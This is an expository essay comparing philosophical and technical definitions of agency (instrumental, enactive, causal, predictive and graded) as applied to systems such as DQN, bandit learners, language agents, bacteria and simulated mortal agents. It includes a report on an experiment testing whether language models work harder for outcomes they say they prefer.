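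Butlin accepts that language agents represent their goals but denies that this is enough for desire. According to the slides, he uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, whose inner state makes him turn on any radio he finds, though he sees nothing good in having radios on. It sounds wrong to say that Radioman wants them on. Butlin therefore also requires, among other things, that a system acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. Smallville's designers wrote the residents' goals, and the residents reflect on their memories but not on the goals. The disagreement is about whether the residents have desires, and both sides count them as agents.

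Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to people treating language agents as "normal agents" that can keep to coherent goals and adapt across contexts. In their view, these systems inherit the unpredictability of language models, including the tendency to make things up. That is a good reason not to rely on a language agent to run a business, but it has less bearing on minimal agency, since people who forget what they set out to do or hold confused beliefs still act.

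### Whether models work harder for what they say they prefer

If desires are dispositions to act, researchers can test for them. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a 2026 experiment that tested whether the preferences language models report are desires in this sense. When researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between two outcomes, its answers are fairly consistent. A model that chooses A over B and B over C will usually choose A over C, and it will generally prefer saving more lives to saving fewer. Some people have taken this consistency as evidence that models have values much as humans do. But humans also put more effort into getting what they value, and a model can't show effort by choosing between two descriptions.

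The researchers needed tasks on which the prompt could affect how well a model did. Standard tests of science, mathematics and programming were unsuitable because even a strongly worded request for the model's best work didn't raise its scores. The researchers instead chose four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese into English.

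The researchers first worked out the preferences of each of seven models from its choices between pairs. Then they told the model that it was entering a competition, for example with an essay on bike lanes, and that if it won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The outcome came from the top third of that model's preferences in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which of the two resulting texts was better, and the researchers counted only the pairs on which all three agreed.

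No model wrote reliably better for the outcomes it preferred on any of the tasks. The estimated effect of a larger difference in preference on the win rate was close to zero, at 0.0040 (95 per cent interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). Models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than in a competition with no stated outcome.

Other changes to the prompt did make a difference, so the judges could evidently detect better writing. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges favoured, which about half would do by chance.

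| Change to the prompt | Effect on quality, according to the judges | Features that moved in the favoured direction |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to make its best effort | Better on all four tasks | 88.1% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | Better essays and grant summaries | 66.1% |
| Offering an outcome the model preferred | No reliable change | 52.5% |
| Offering a harmful outcome, such as funding bioweapons | Worse overall | 40.7% |

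The same competition did affect the models' writing when the prize was harmful, which helps to answer the objection that they may have realised it was fictional. The researchers add that when models reasoned in writing before answering, they seldom expressed suspicion and more often took the story at face value. The experiment has no human comparison, though. People might not write noticeably better essays to help distant pandas either, and it would be useful to know how large an effect to expect from someone who really cares.

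The harmful outcomes also complicate the claim that reported preferences have no influence. Among the ordinary outcomes, the only clear effect was that the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low. This could reflect a desire to prevent those policies or a habit of responding poorly to anything that resembles a harmful request. The researchers suspect that training produced the reaction to harmful prompts, which makes the second explanation more likely, but the experiment can't rule out the first.

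*Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues only that we should assume by default that models lack desires, until there is evidence against it. That seems fair for the preferences in the experiment. On Stalnaker's theory, a model that wanted to save the pandas would have written a better essay, since it was able to. The result is weaker evidence that the residents of Smallville lack desires. The program includes their goals in each request for a plan, and the goals visibly affect what the residents do, whereas the preferences in the experiment were answers to a questionnaire.

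The result also barely changes the case for or against calling the models agents. On the instrumental view, a model's goal comes from the reward that trained it, not from the preferences it reports. Training on single replies, for instance, scores only the reply, so an outcome that a sponsor pays for afterwards would never have affected the score. A request for more effort is different, because it changes what counts as a good reply. A model trained this way could be an agent within each reply and still have no reason to try harder in order to help the pandas.

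## A bacterium and the demand that goals be an agent's own

Every trained system discussed so far got its standard of success from somebody else. Programmers gave DQN its game score, and contractors' rankings supplied the scores that trained InstructGPT. Some biologists and philosophers argue that a goal imposed from outside can't make a system an agent. One of their examples of a real agent is a bacterium swimming towards food.

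*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. The cell's receptors adapt over a few seconds, so it can compare the present concentration of a nutrient with the recent one. If the concentration has been rising, the cell tumbles less often and keeps going the same way for longer.

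This is enough to bring it to food without steering. Suppose a cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 2 seconds on average towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run in each direction takes 3 seconds in total and leaves the cell 40 − 20 = 20 micrometres closer. If both directions are equally likely after a tumble, the cell approaches the food at about 7 micrometres a second on average. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, point out that the cell registers only a series of changes in concentration, which vary with what its flagella do, and has no access to its own movement through space.

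The bacterium is in an interaction loop because each run changes what it senses next, and reaching food helps keep it alive. But it inherited its rule for tumbling, and finding food doesn't change that rule. Its brief memory tracks the concentration of sugar. If rising concentrations began to lead to poison, the cell would keep swimming toward it. The bacterium therefore fails the learning condition that DQN meets, so on the instrumental view it is not an agent, although DQN is.

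### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They belong to the enactive tradition, which traces the mind to how living things maintain themselves, and they set three conditions for agency.

Their first condition, individuality, requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A cell does this because its chemical reactions produce a membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. A clock's parts are also joined, but what belongs to the clock "as a clock" depends on people who want to tell the time. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another, without end.

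The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues don't define this by who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind. Nor do they define it by statistical influence, because a person diving off a cliff falls in almost the same way as one who slips. What matters is that the system changes the terms of its interaction with the environment:

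dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is a set of conditions on how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third applies only during some period T, when the system's own state changes one of the conditions, p. For example, the diver's muscles end her contact with the rock, and gravity then pulls her down.

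The third condition, normativity, requires a system's activity to serve a norm that comes from the system itself, so that the activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because a planet can't fail to obey the laws of physics. A bacterium can fail to find food, and this is bad for the bacterium whatever anyone else thinks, because its chemical reactions stop without food.

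Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the activity? | Serves its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
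| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their full definition makes self-maintenance more precise. It describes an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down without the others. The network must also alter its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes. The definition doesn't mention learning, and it doesn't require life, since the processes could in principle be habits or patterns of brain activity.

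DQN is arguably the source of its moves, but it fails the other two conditions. Its weights stay in the computer's memory whether it plays well or badly, and nothing it does in a game helps to keep the program running. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises "an externally fixed function" should not serve as a model of agency.

Real *E. coli* fits their account less neatly than the table suggests. The table specifies chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) that depends on the cell's metabolism. But the biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolise. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole system, acts as an external constraint on that system. They leave open what to say about reflexes that work independently of the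 rest of the organism but still benefit it. Some of the bacterium's swimming may be of this kind, which would make their leading example a borderline case.

### Whether it matters who set the goal

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues more bluntly against artificial agents. A cell manufactures itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane with channels, and the membrane maintains the internal conditions that metabolism needs. Jaeger argues that an organism's primary goal is to keep this process going, and that nobody gave it that goal. Programs, by contrast, get their instructions, data and objectives from people. He accepts that machine learning can make this hard to notice, because engineers now specify objectives very indirectly, but he thinks a program still acts only on an agent's behalf.

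Jaeger also goes further than Barandiaran and colleagues by tying agency to how a system is built. Computers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes encode the enzymes that read them. He concludes that no program on an ordinary computer could be an agent, even inside a robot.

One reply is that animals didn't choose their rewards either. Natural selection made sugar taste good, so an animal that seeks it pursues a goal it had no part in setting. If a system is an agent only when its goals originate with it, then animals aren't agents either.

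Jaeger could answer that a programmer has purposes and evolution doesn't. This is true, but it's hard to see why it should matter. If a programmer had picked DQN's reward by rolling dice, the reward would serve nobody's purpose, but DQN would be no more of an agent. In *From reinforcement learning to agency*, Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2023) reject any distinction between evolved and engineered systems. They treat goal-directed behaviour as the common feature of intelligent systems and place clocks, simple control circuits, animals and people on a single scale.

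Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer, because their condition doesn't depend on who set the goal. The bacterium needs food now, however it came to have its tumbling rule, whereas DQN doesn't need points. They also allow that some norms come from outside. A person adopts social norms from others, but she then acts on them, and succeeding or failing affects her. DQN's failures also affect it, since training changes its weights. The remaining difference is that these changes don't affect whether DQN continues to exist.

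In discussing whether self-maintenance could make things seem good or bad to a system, Butlin and colleagues say it isn't clear why agency that serves self-maintenance should differ from agency directed at external goals. They don't develop the point, but ordinary examples support it. Some people go hungry to write poems or risk their lives to climb mountains. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that such activities maintain other things, such as a person's habits or sense of who she is. This avoids the counterexamples but makes the condition much easier to meet.

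Animals that sacrifice themselves pose a similar difficulty for Jaeger. He explains most cases by the benefit to relatives or other members of the species. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder may well help her sisters, but her self-manufacture ends. The sting therefore succeeds by a standard that comes from natural selection, not from what keeps that bee alive.

Abel and colleagues apply their argument about arbitrary choices to the first two conditions as well. One could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions can likewise depend on which variables one uses to describe cause and effect. *Defining Agency* partly answers this by drawing the boundary around the processes that depend on one another. But Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a modeller can often choose what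 counts as changing the terms of an interaction. They also leave open whether parts of the environment that regularly depend on an agent belong to the agent.

The fact that DQN's goal came from outside is a better reason to doubt that anything is at stake for DQN than to doubt that it pursues a goal. An employee who takes on a project from her manager still pursues the project's goal. A defender of the enactive account would reply that she was already an agent with needs of her own and could have refused, whereas DQN could neither accept nor refuse its goal. That difference is real, but the bacterium never accepted its goal either, so the ability to accept or refuse a goal can't be what makes the bacterium an agent.

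### Rewards for keeping the body in balance

Engineers could try to meet the enactive demand by making a learner's reward depend on its own internal condition. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the mathematics for this as a theory of animals. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. In their theory, each quantity hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*, and the animal's drive is a measure of how far it is from all of them:

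D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D before − D after

For a single quantity, if n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal that raises blood sugar by 15 units then gives a reward of 400 − 25 = 375 to an animal 20 units below its set point, and 225 − 0 = 225 to one 15 units below. The hungrier animal gets a larger reward from the same meal, which would be a punishment for an animal already at its set point.

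Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts later rewards, the policy that collects the most reward is also the policy that keeps it closest to its set points over time. Without discounting, the proof fails. Each step's reward is a difference between two drives, so all the drives in between cancel out and the total depends only on the first and the last. Suppose that n and m are equal, so that the drive is simply the distance, and that a hungry animal can eat now or one step later:

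| | Drive at each step | Rewards | Total with γ = 1 | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats now | 20, 5, 5 | 15, 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Eats later | 20, 20, 5 | 0, 15 | 15 | 13.5 |

Only an animal that discounts future rewards has a reason to eat now rather than later. Keramati and Gutkin offer this to explain why animals discount rewards.

The theory also covers preparing for a disturbance in advance. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. The drop in temperature faded away over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so the signal evidently now triggered a warming response. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same. However, each simulated animal made only one choice a day, and its reward added up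 the effects of that choice over 24 hours. On the instrumental view, this makes the simulation close to a contextual bandit problem, although the theory applies equally well to longer sequences of choices.

Homeostatic reward doesn't by itself meet Barandiaran and colleagues' demand that goals be an agent's own. A real animal has a set point for temperature because it dies if it gets too hot or too cold. In the simulation, temperature is a number that Keramati and Gutkin programmed the simulation to keep near another number, and the program runs just as well when the two are far apart. The reward depends on a variable called "internal", but a programmer chose the reward, as with DQN. In Sutton and Barto's scheme, the simulated body is also part of the environment, because the learner can't change it at will.

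### The embodied mortal agent

A more recent system adds the possibility of death. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built what they call an embodied mortal agent. Its simulated body starts with 350 points of health, which never increase, and its life ends when they reach zero.

In each encounter, one of several simulated partners makes a request. The system can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose protection as a fair exchange, refuse but appeal for protection, or refuse in silence. At full health, either kind of answer lowers health by about 1.75 points, a refusal with an appeal lowers it by 0.25, and silence doesn't lower it. Ageing then lowers it by another 4 points unless the partner protects the system. Answering therefore does less damage on average than silence if it brings protection more than about 44 per cent of the time. All these losses grow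 as health declines, nearly doubling towards the end.

The system's reward is the change in its expected remaining life. Knowledge of how damage works is built in, but the system has to learn which partners protect it, and after which responses. Some systems had partners who tended to protect them if they answered a polite request with an appeal and a businesslike request with a proposed exchange. Chen and Chen reversed this pattern for the others. After 60 encounters, each group had learned to favour the responses that tended to bring protection from its partners.

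Chen and Chen then compared two ways of continuing the lives of 200 of these experienced systems. Systems that used what they had learned about styles of request and particular partners lasted 1.4 encounters (about 5 per cent) longer than systems that pooled all their evidence. A second set of 200 gave a similar result. Health also affected the systems' choices, but only slightly. When they were close to death, taking it into account shifted about 5 percentage points of probability from some responses to others.

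To find out what mortality contributed, Chen and Chen continued each life under three sets of rules. Under the first, damage accumulated until death. Under the second, the system's health returned to its earlier level after every encounter. Under the third, its health never changed. In all three, the systems kept what they had learned about their partners, and a well-chosen response raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. That response left the system better off at the start of the next encounter only under the first set of rules.

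This last result was guaranteed, because restoring a system's health removes any difference in health. The comparison is more informative about learning, since it shows that the system's use of language didn't depend on its ability to die. Under the second and third sets of rules, the system worked for an outside score that gave 4 points for protection and deducted points for its response. These amounts matched the damage to its body at full health. Much the same behaviour therefore raised a score in one case and helped the system survive in the other.

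Chen and Chen don't claim to fully meet the enactive demand. They say self-production, and norms that arise from a system's own organisation, are a stronger target than theirs. Their system's death is a rule in a program, and its health doesn't affect anything the computer needs to run. They could also save a system and continue its life in several different ways from that point, so the death of one copy left the saved original intact.

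It is also doubtful whether the system is an agent on the instrumental view. It uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose the response that it estimates will leave it the longest remaining life after the present encounter. It learns how likely each response is to bring immediate protection, and its responses don't affect which request comes next, so the problem is close to a contextual bandit. The system takes the future into account through the estimate of remaining life, which Chen and Chen calculated from their own rules about damage, much as the overseer supplied the foresight in MONA. In its favour, its responses do change its later health. But unlike R-Max, it is given the rules for those changes rather than learning them.

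A simpler machine might come closer to meeting the enactive demand. Suppose nobody rescues the can-collecting robot when its battery runs flat. The controller keeps the battery charged by returning to the base, and the battery powers the controller. Each would run down without the other, so together they seem to fit the wording of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, although the robot makes none of its own parts and Jaeger would certainly reject it. Staying charged would then be the robot's own norm in their sense, but its programmer would still have chosen the goal of collecting cans.

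## What other definitions of agency say about the same systems

The instrumental view classifies DQN as an agent but not a bacterium, and the enactive account does the opposite. Both definitions depend on something other than a system's behaviour, either how the system learned or what keeps it in existence. Other researchers define agency by how a system would respond to a change, or by how best to predict what it does. Most of these definitions also classify DQN as an agent, but they differ on bandit learners, planners and copies.

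### Systems that would adapt if their actions had other effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent roughly as anything whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

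Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had time to learn this, it would start going left.

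To turn this into a test, Kenton and colleagues separate events from the rules behind them, which they call mechanisms. The position of the cheese in one trial is an event. The 0.9 chance of its being on the right is a mechanism, and so is the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism, keeps the others fixed, and looks for a change in the policy. Two further checks show why the policy changed:

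- If the policy stops responding once the choice has no effects, the system was responding because of what its choice led to. The choice is then a decision.
- If the policy goes on responding to changes in how some outcome comes about, even when that outcome leads to nothing else, the system values the outcome for its own sake.

The mouse values cheese in this sense. It responds to the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One of these, that agents always find the best policy, is a strong assumption to make about real learners.

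A bandit learner passes the test. If one arm gives an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.4, UCB1 learns to pull the first arm most of the time, and if the two averages were swapped, it would learn to prefer the second. If both arms average 0.55, the choice has no effect on the reward, and lowering both averages to 0.2 gives the learner no reason to favour either arm. (One of the five assumptions rules out idle switching between equally good policies.) The pull is therefore a decision, and the reward is what the learner values.

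Kenton and colleagues reach this verdict themselves in an appendix, where they work through a bandit algorithm. They begin with two pulls, where the first arm pulled and its reward influence the policy for the second pull, and then merge the two steps into one diagram. In the master's thesis *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) uses the same example to show how one system can be described both as a series of updates and as a single agent that seeks reward.

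The causal test and Butlin's definition differ on what an output has to affect. Under the causal test, it is enough that a pull affects its own reward and that the learner can adapt to this. Butlin also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value.

The causal test can detect this further sensitivity if the experimenter changes how stories affect readers. If gossip and local news swapped their effects in the two-visit news game, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 would switch its first story from local news to gossip. The myopic recommender would show gossip first in both cases. So it is an agent with respect to the present click, but it doesn't choose stories for their effect on the next visit. This seems a better description than a plain yes or no.

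Kenton and colleagues treat the whole process of reinforcement learning as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces. A frozen DQN, for example, would go on making the same moves if somebody reversed the joystick. Similarly, they say that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room.

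The woman who can no longer learn but still cooks dinner is less of a problem for this definition than for the view that agents must be able to learn. If somebody tells her that a ring on the cooker is broken, she can use another one. Kenton and colleagues allow this sort of adaptation, since they count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell them when the consequences of their actions change. By the same reasoning, a planner seems to qualify if it recalculates when its programmer enters the new figures. The network that learned to play the eleven-armed bandit only partly qualifies. With its weights fixed, it still adjusts when the target moves to a new arm, but it would presumably keep pulling the eleventh arm first even if that arm no longer provided any information.

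Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, AlexNet appears to be an agent during training. One of their examples has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. They count the critic as an agent in its own right, although its only goal is accurate prediction. AlexNet in training also adjusts its outputs to make them more accurate, and it would learn different answers if the labels changed. Anyone who assumes, as Butlin does, that AlexNet isn't an agent will find the causal definition too broad.

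### Predicting behaviour from a goal or from a rule

Kenton and colleagues present their definition as a possible elaboration of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, one of several strategies he distinguishes for predicting what a system will do. One can predict from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up (the physical stance), from what the system is built to do (the design stance), or by treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a chess program, the intentional stance is usually far easier to use.

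Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this contrast into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one on which it is a "device" that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and one on which it is an agent that pursues a goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) / [P(behaviour | goal) + P(behaviour | rule)]

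In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals are the four balloons, and the calculation allows for an agent that makes mistakes. Each possible rule assigns a move to every combination of the last move and what is directly in front of the triangle. There are 24 such combinations and four moves, so there are over 100 trillion possible rules.

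Suppose the triangle makes ten moves along an empty corridor towards one balloon, each of them the only best move, and the other balloons lie the opposite way. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, this path has a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44 if the triangle is pursuing a goal. The 1/4 is for the choice of balloon, and the 1/11 allows for every possible error rate. If the triangle is instead following a rule, and all ten moves came in the same situation, the probability is 6/(11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.87. A path with many turns usually favours the goal explanation more strongly, because a rule must include a separate reaction for each situation while the goal stays the same.

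The table gives their results as negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Score for a rule | Score for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
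| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The fifth result depends on allowing agents to change goals. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the goal's score rises to 92.1 and the rule becomes the better explanation.

The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so nothing inside it made it an agent on one path and a device on another. The method classifies systems by behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues accept this and give the example of AlphaGo's policy network playing without search. The network only reacts to positions, but it strongly invites the intentional stance because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. The supervised copy of Stockfish should be classified the same way. So, presumably, should a program that looks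 up perfect endgame moves in a table, which is a good reason not to treat the method as a complete account of agency.

Kenton and colleagues add two objections. First, the rock in the pipe may count as an agent because it behaves exactly as something that wanted to block the pipe would. Second, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, its goal can't be much simpler to state than a rule for what it does. "Pull the first arm" is about as short as "get the most reward", so a two-armed bandit learner is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, also treat the thermostat as borderline.

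The result also depends on which rules the observer considers. The triangle's rules covered only the last move and the next square. If a rule could be any computer program, some rules would work out the shortest path to a balloon, and "device" would include everything an agent can do, with descriptions longer by only a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. They also note the opposite danger, that everything may look like an agent if the goal explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes.

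A related measure does without the rival rule. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance. They build a model of a system that pursues the goal with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible, choose the level that predicts best, and calculate

average ln(probability from the model) − ln(probability from chance)

A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score therefore measures the degree of goal-directedness, and it is always zero for a goal that the system can't affect. But a reliable thermostat could also score 0.69 for each decision to switch the heating on or off, so a high score doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a mouse.

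MacDermott and colleagues offer their measure partly as an improvement on the causal test, which gives only a yes or no and needs a person to label which variables are mechanisms. A reader also questioned this labelling, in a comment on a web forum summary of *Discovering Agents* that has the same title as the paper. People can change their whole policy in response to a single event, so the distinction between events and mechanisms may not apply to them. The objection matters less for DQN, whose policy normally changes slowly over many games.

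### Whether every verdict depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that no such test can settle once and for all whether a system is an agent. Their conditions for agency, taken mainly from the enactive account, are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on an arbitrary commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

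To argue that agency depends on where the boundary of a system is drawn, Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of what she is exploring. Similarly, moving the boundary of a learning program can change which policy is best for it. This looks more like a change of subject than evidence that agency is relative, since a person and a person with a stick are different systems. Kenton and colleagues' actor and critic are two agents in a detailed diagram and one agent in a coarser one. Both diagrams can be accurate, just as a firm and its employees can all be agents. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and don't rest their case on the boundary alone.

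The second condition depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a model includes a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the accuracy of its readings. The blueprint counts as the decision in this model, but if it is left out, the thermometer does. They deny that this is a contradiction, because "thermometer" in the smaller model also covers the process that produced it, including the designer's choice. The smaller model therefore doesn't show that the thermometer itself decides anything. Kenton and colleagues limit the choice of variables to those that somebody could measure and alter, but they concede that the level of detail may still affect whether their test identifies an agent.

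Goals look more vulnerable, because a reward function that gives zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system might do, so behaviour alone never picks out a single goal. But that reward function doesn't help predict what the system will do, and it would score zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Likewise, giving the rock a goal of rolling downhill adds no predictions to those of physics. Abel and colleagues would answer that judging goals by how well they predict behaviour is itself a commitment, and Orseau and colleagues' difficulty in deciding which rules to allow shows that this commitment can matter. But it matters much more for thermostats and bandit learners than for rocks.

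On adaptation, they cite Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The obvious reply is to specify what the system adapts to. A frozen DQN adapts its moves to the screen but not to a reversed joystick, and both facts hold however we define adaptation. Kenton and colleagues define agency by the second kind of adaptation, to changes like the reversed joystick.

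In physics, a passenger's speed depends on the frame of reference, such as the train or the ground, and neither frame is more correct. Abel and colleagues make a good case that claims about agency also depend on an unstated frame. They don't show that all such frames are equally good, and they leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, though they mention predictive power as a candidate.

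### Agency in degrees

If different accounts pick out different features, one response is to record each feature separately. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** begins with seeking out or maintaining some state in many situations. A higher level requires choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes, which excludes habit.
- **Autonomy** begins with acting without a prompt and increases as a system relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
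- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning** begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, a requirement that Dung takes from Butlin.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons, which Dung links to having beliefs and being able to reflect on them.

The table places three systems on these dimensions. Dung discusses game-playing systems and bacteria. The UCB1 entries and the intentionality entries are inferred.

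| Dimension | DQN | UCB1 in a simulated bandit | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | Acts unprompted and learns | Acts unprompted and learns, but only about its arms | Acts unprompted, with inherited rules |
| Efficacy | Low, in a virtual world | Low, in a virtual world | Higher, in the physical world |
| Planning | Minimal | None | None |
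| Intentionality | None | None | None |

For Dung, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, DQN has more agency than UCB1. DQN and the bacterium can't be ranked, because DQN scores higher on planning and the bacterium scores higher on efficacy. This result summarizes the dispute between the instrumental and enactive views more fairly than a verdict for either side would, but it leaves out the bacterium's need for food, which matters most to enactivists.

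Some of Dung's dimensions are open to question. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy. It seems more natural to say they have lost power rather than agency. Similarly, connecting DQN to a real robot arm would give it more influence without changing how it chooses. Dung also counts only learned sensitivity to instrumental value, so a planner that is given its model instead of learning it appears to score nothing for planning.

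The dimensions also don't remove the need for a minimum standard. For Dung, a system with no goal-directedness isn't an agent. Like Dennett, he decides whether a system has goals by asking whether attributing them helps to predict, understand or control it. He denies goals to a pocket calculator but says that large language models have the goal of predicting text accurately. It is unclear whether AlexNet has goals by this test.

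### Where the accounts disagree

In the table below, "own" means that the account's proponents state the verdict themselves, at least for that kind of system, and "inferred" means that the verdict is inferred from their definitions. Abel and colleagues have no column because their argument implies that each verdict holds only relative to a frame.

| System | Instrumental view | Enactive account | Causal test | Agents and devices | Five dimensions |
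|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN in training | Yes (own) | No (inferred) | Yes (own) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (own) |
| DQN, frozen | Yes (own) | No (inferred) | No (own) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| UCB1 playing a bandit | No (own) | No (inferred) | Yes (own) | Borderline (inferred) | Yes, without planning (inferred) |
| Network trained on eleven arms | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Borderline (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
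| Myopic news recommender | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, for the present click (inferred) | Probably yes (inferred) | Yes, without planning (inferred) |
| AlexNet in training | No (own) | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Supervised copy of a player, frozen | No (own) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Language model trained on long tasks | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, in training (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
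| Planner with a supplied model | No (own) | No (inferred) | Yes, if told of changes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Thermostat | No (own) | No (inferred) | No, without its designers (own) | Borderline (own) | Barely (inferred) |
| Bacterium | No (inferred) | Yes (own) | No (inferred) | Probably no (inferred) | Yes (own) |

The bacterium is probably a device under the definition in "Agents and Devices". It tumbles in random directions on its way to food, so a rule about when it tumbles should predict its path better than the goal of reaching food.

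The accounts disagree most sharply about the frozen DQN and UCB1, the ordinary bandit learner. Butlin's verdicts depend on what shaped a system's outputs in the past. The frozen DQN therefore counts as an agent, because it learned to make moves for the sake of later reward, while UCB1 doesn't, because its learning never took account of anything beyond the next payout. Kenton and colleagues reach the opposite verdicts because they consider what would change a system's outputs now. UCB1 responds whenever its arms change, but the frozen DQN can't respond if its moves stop working.

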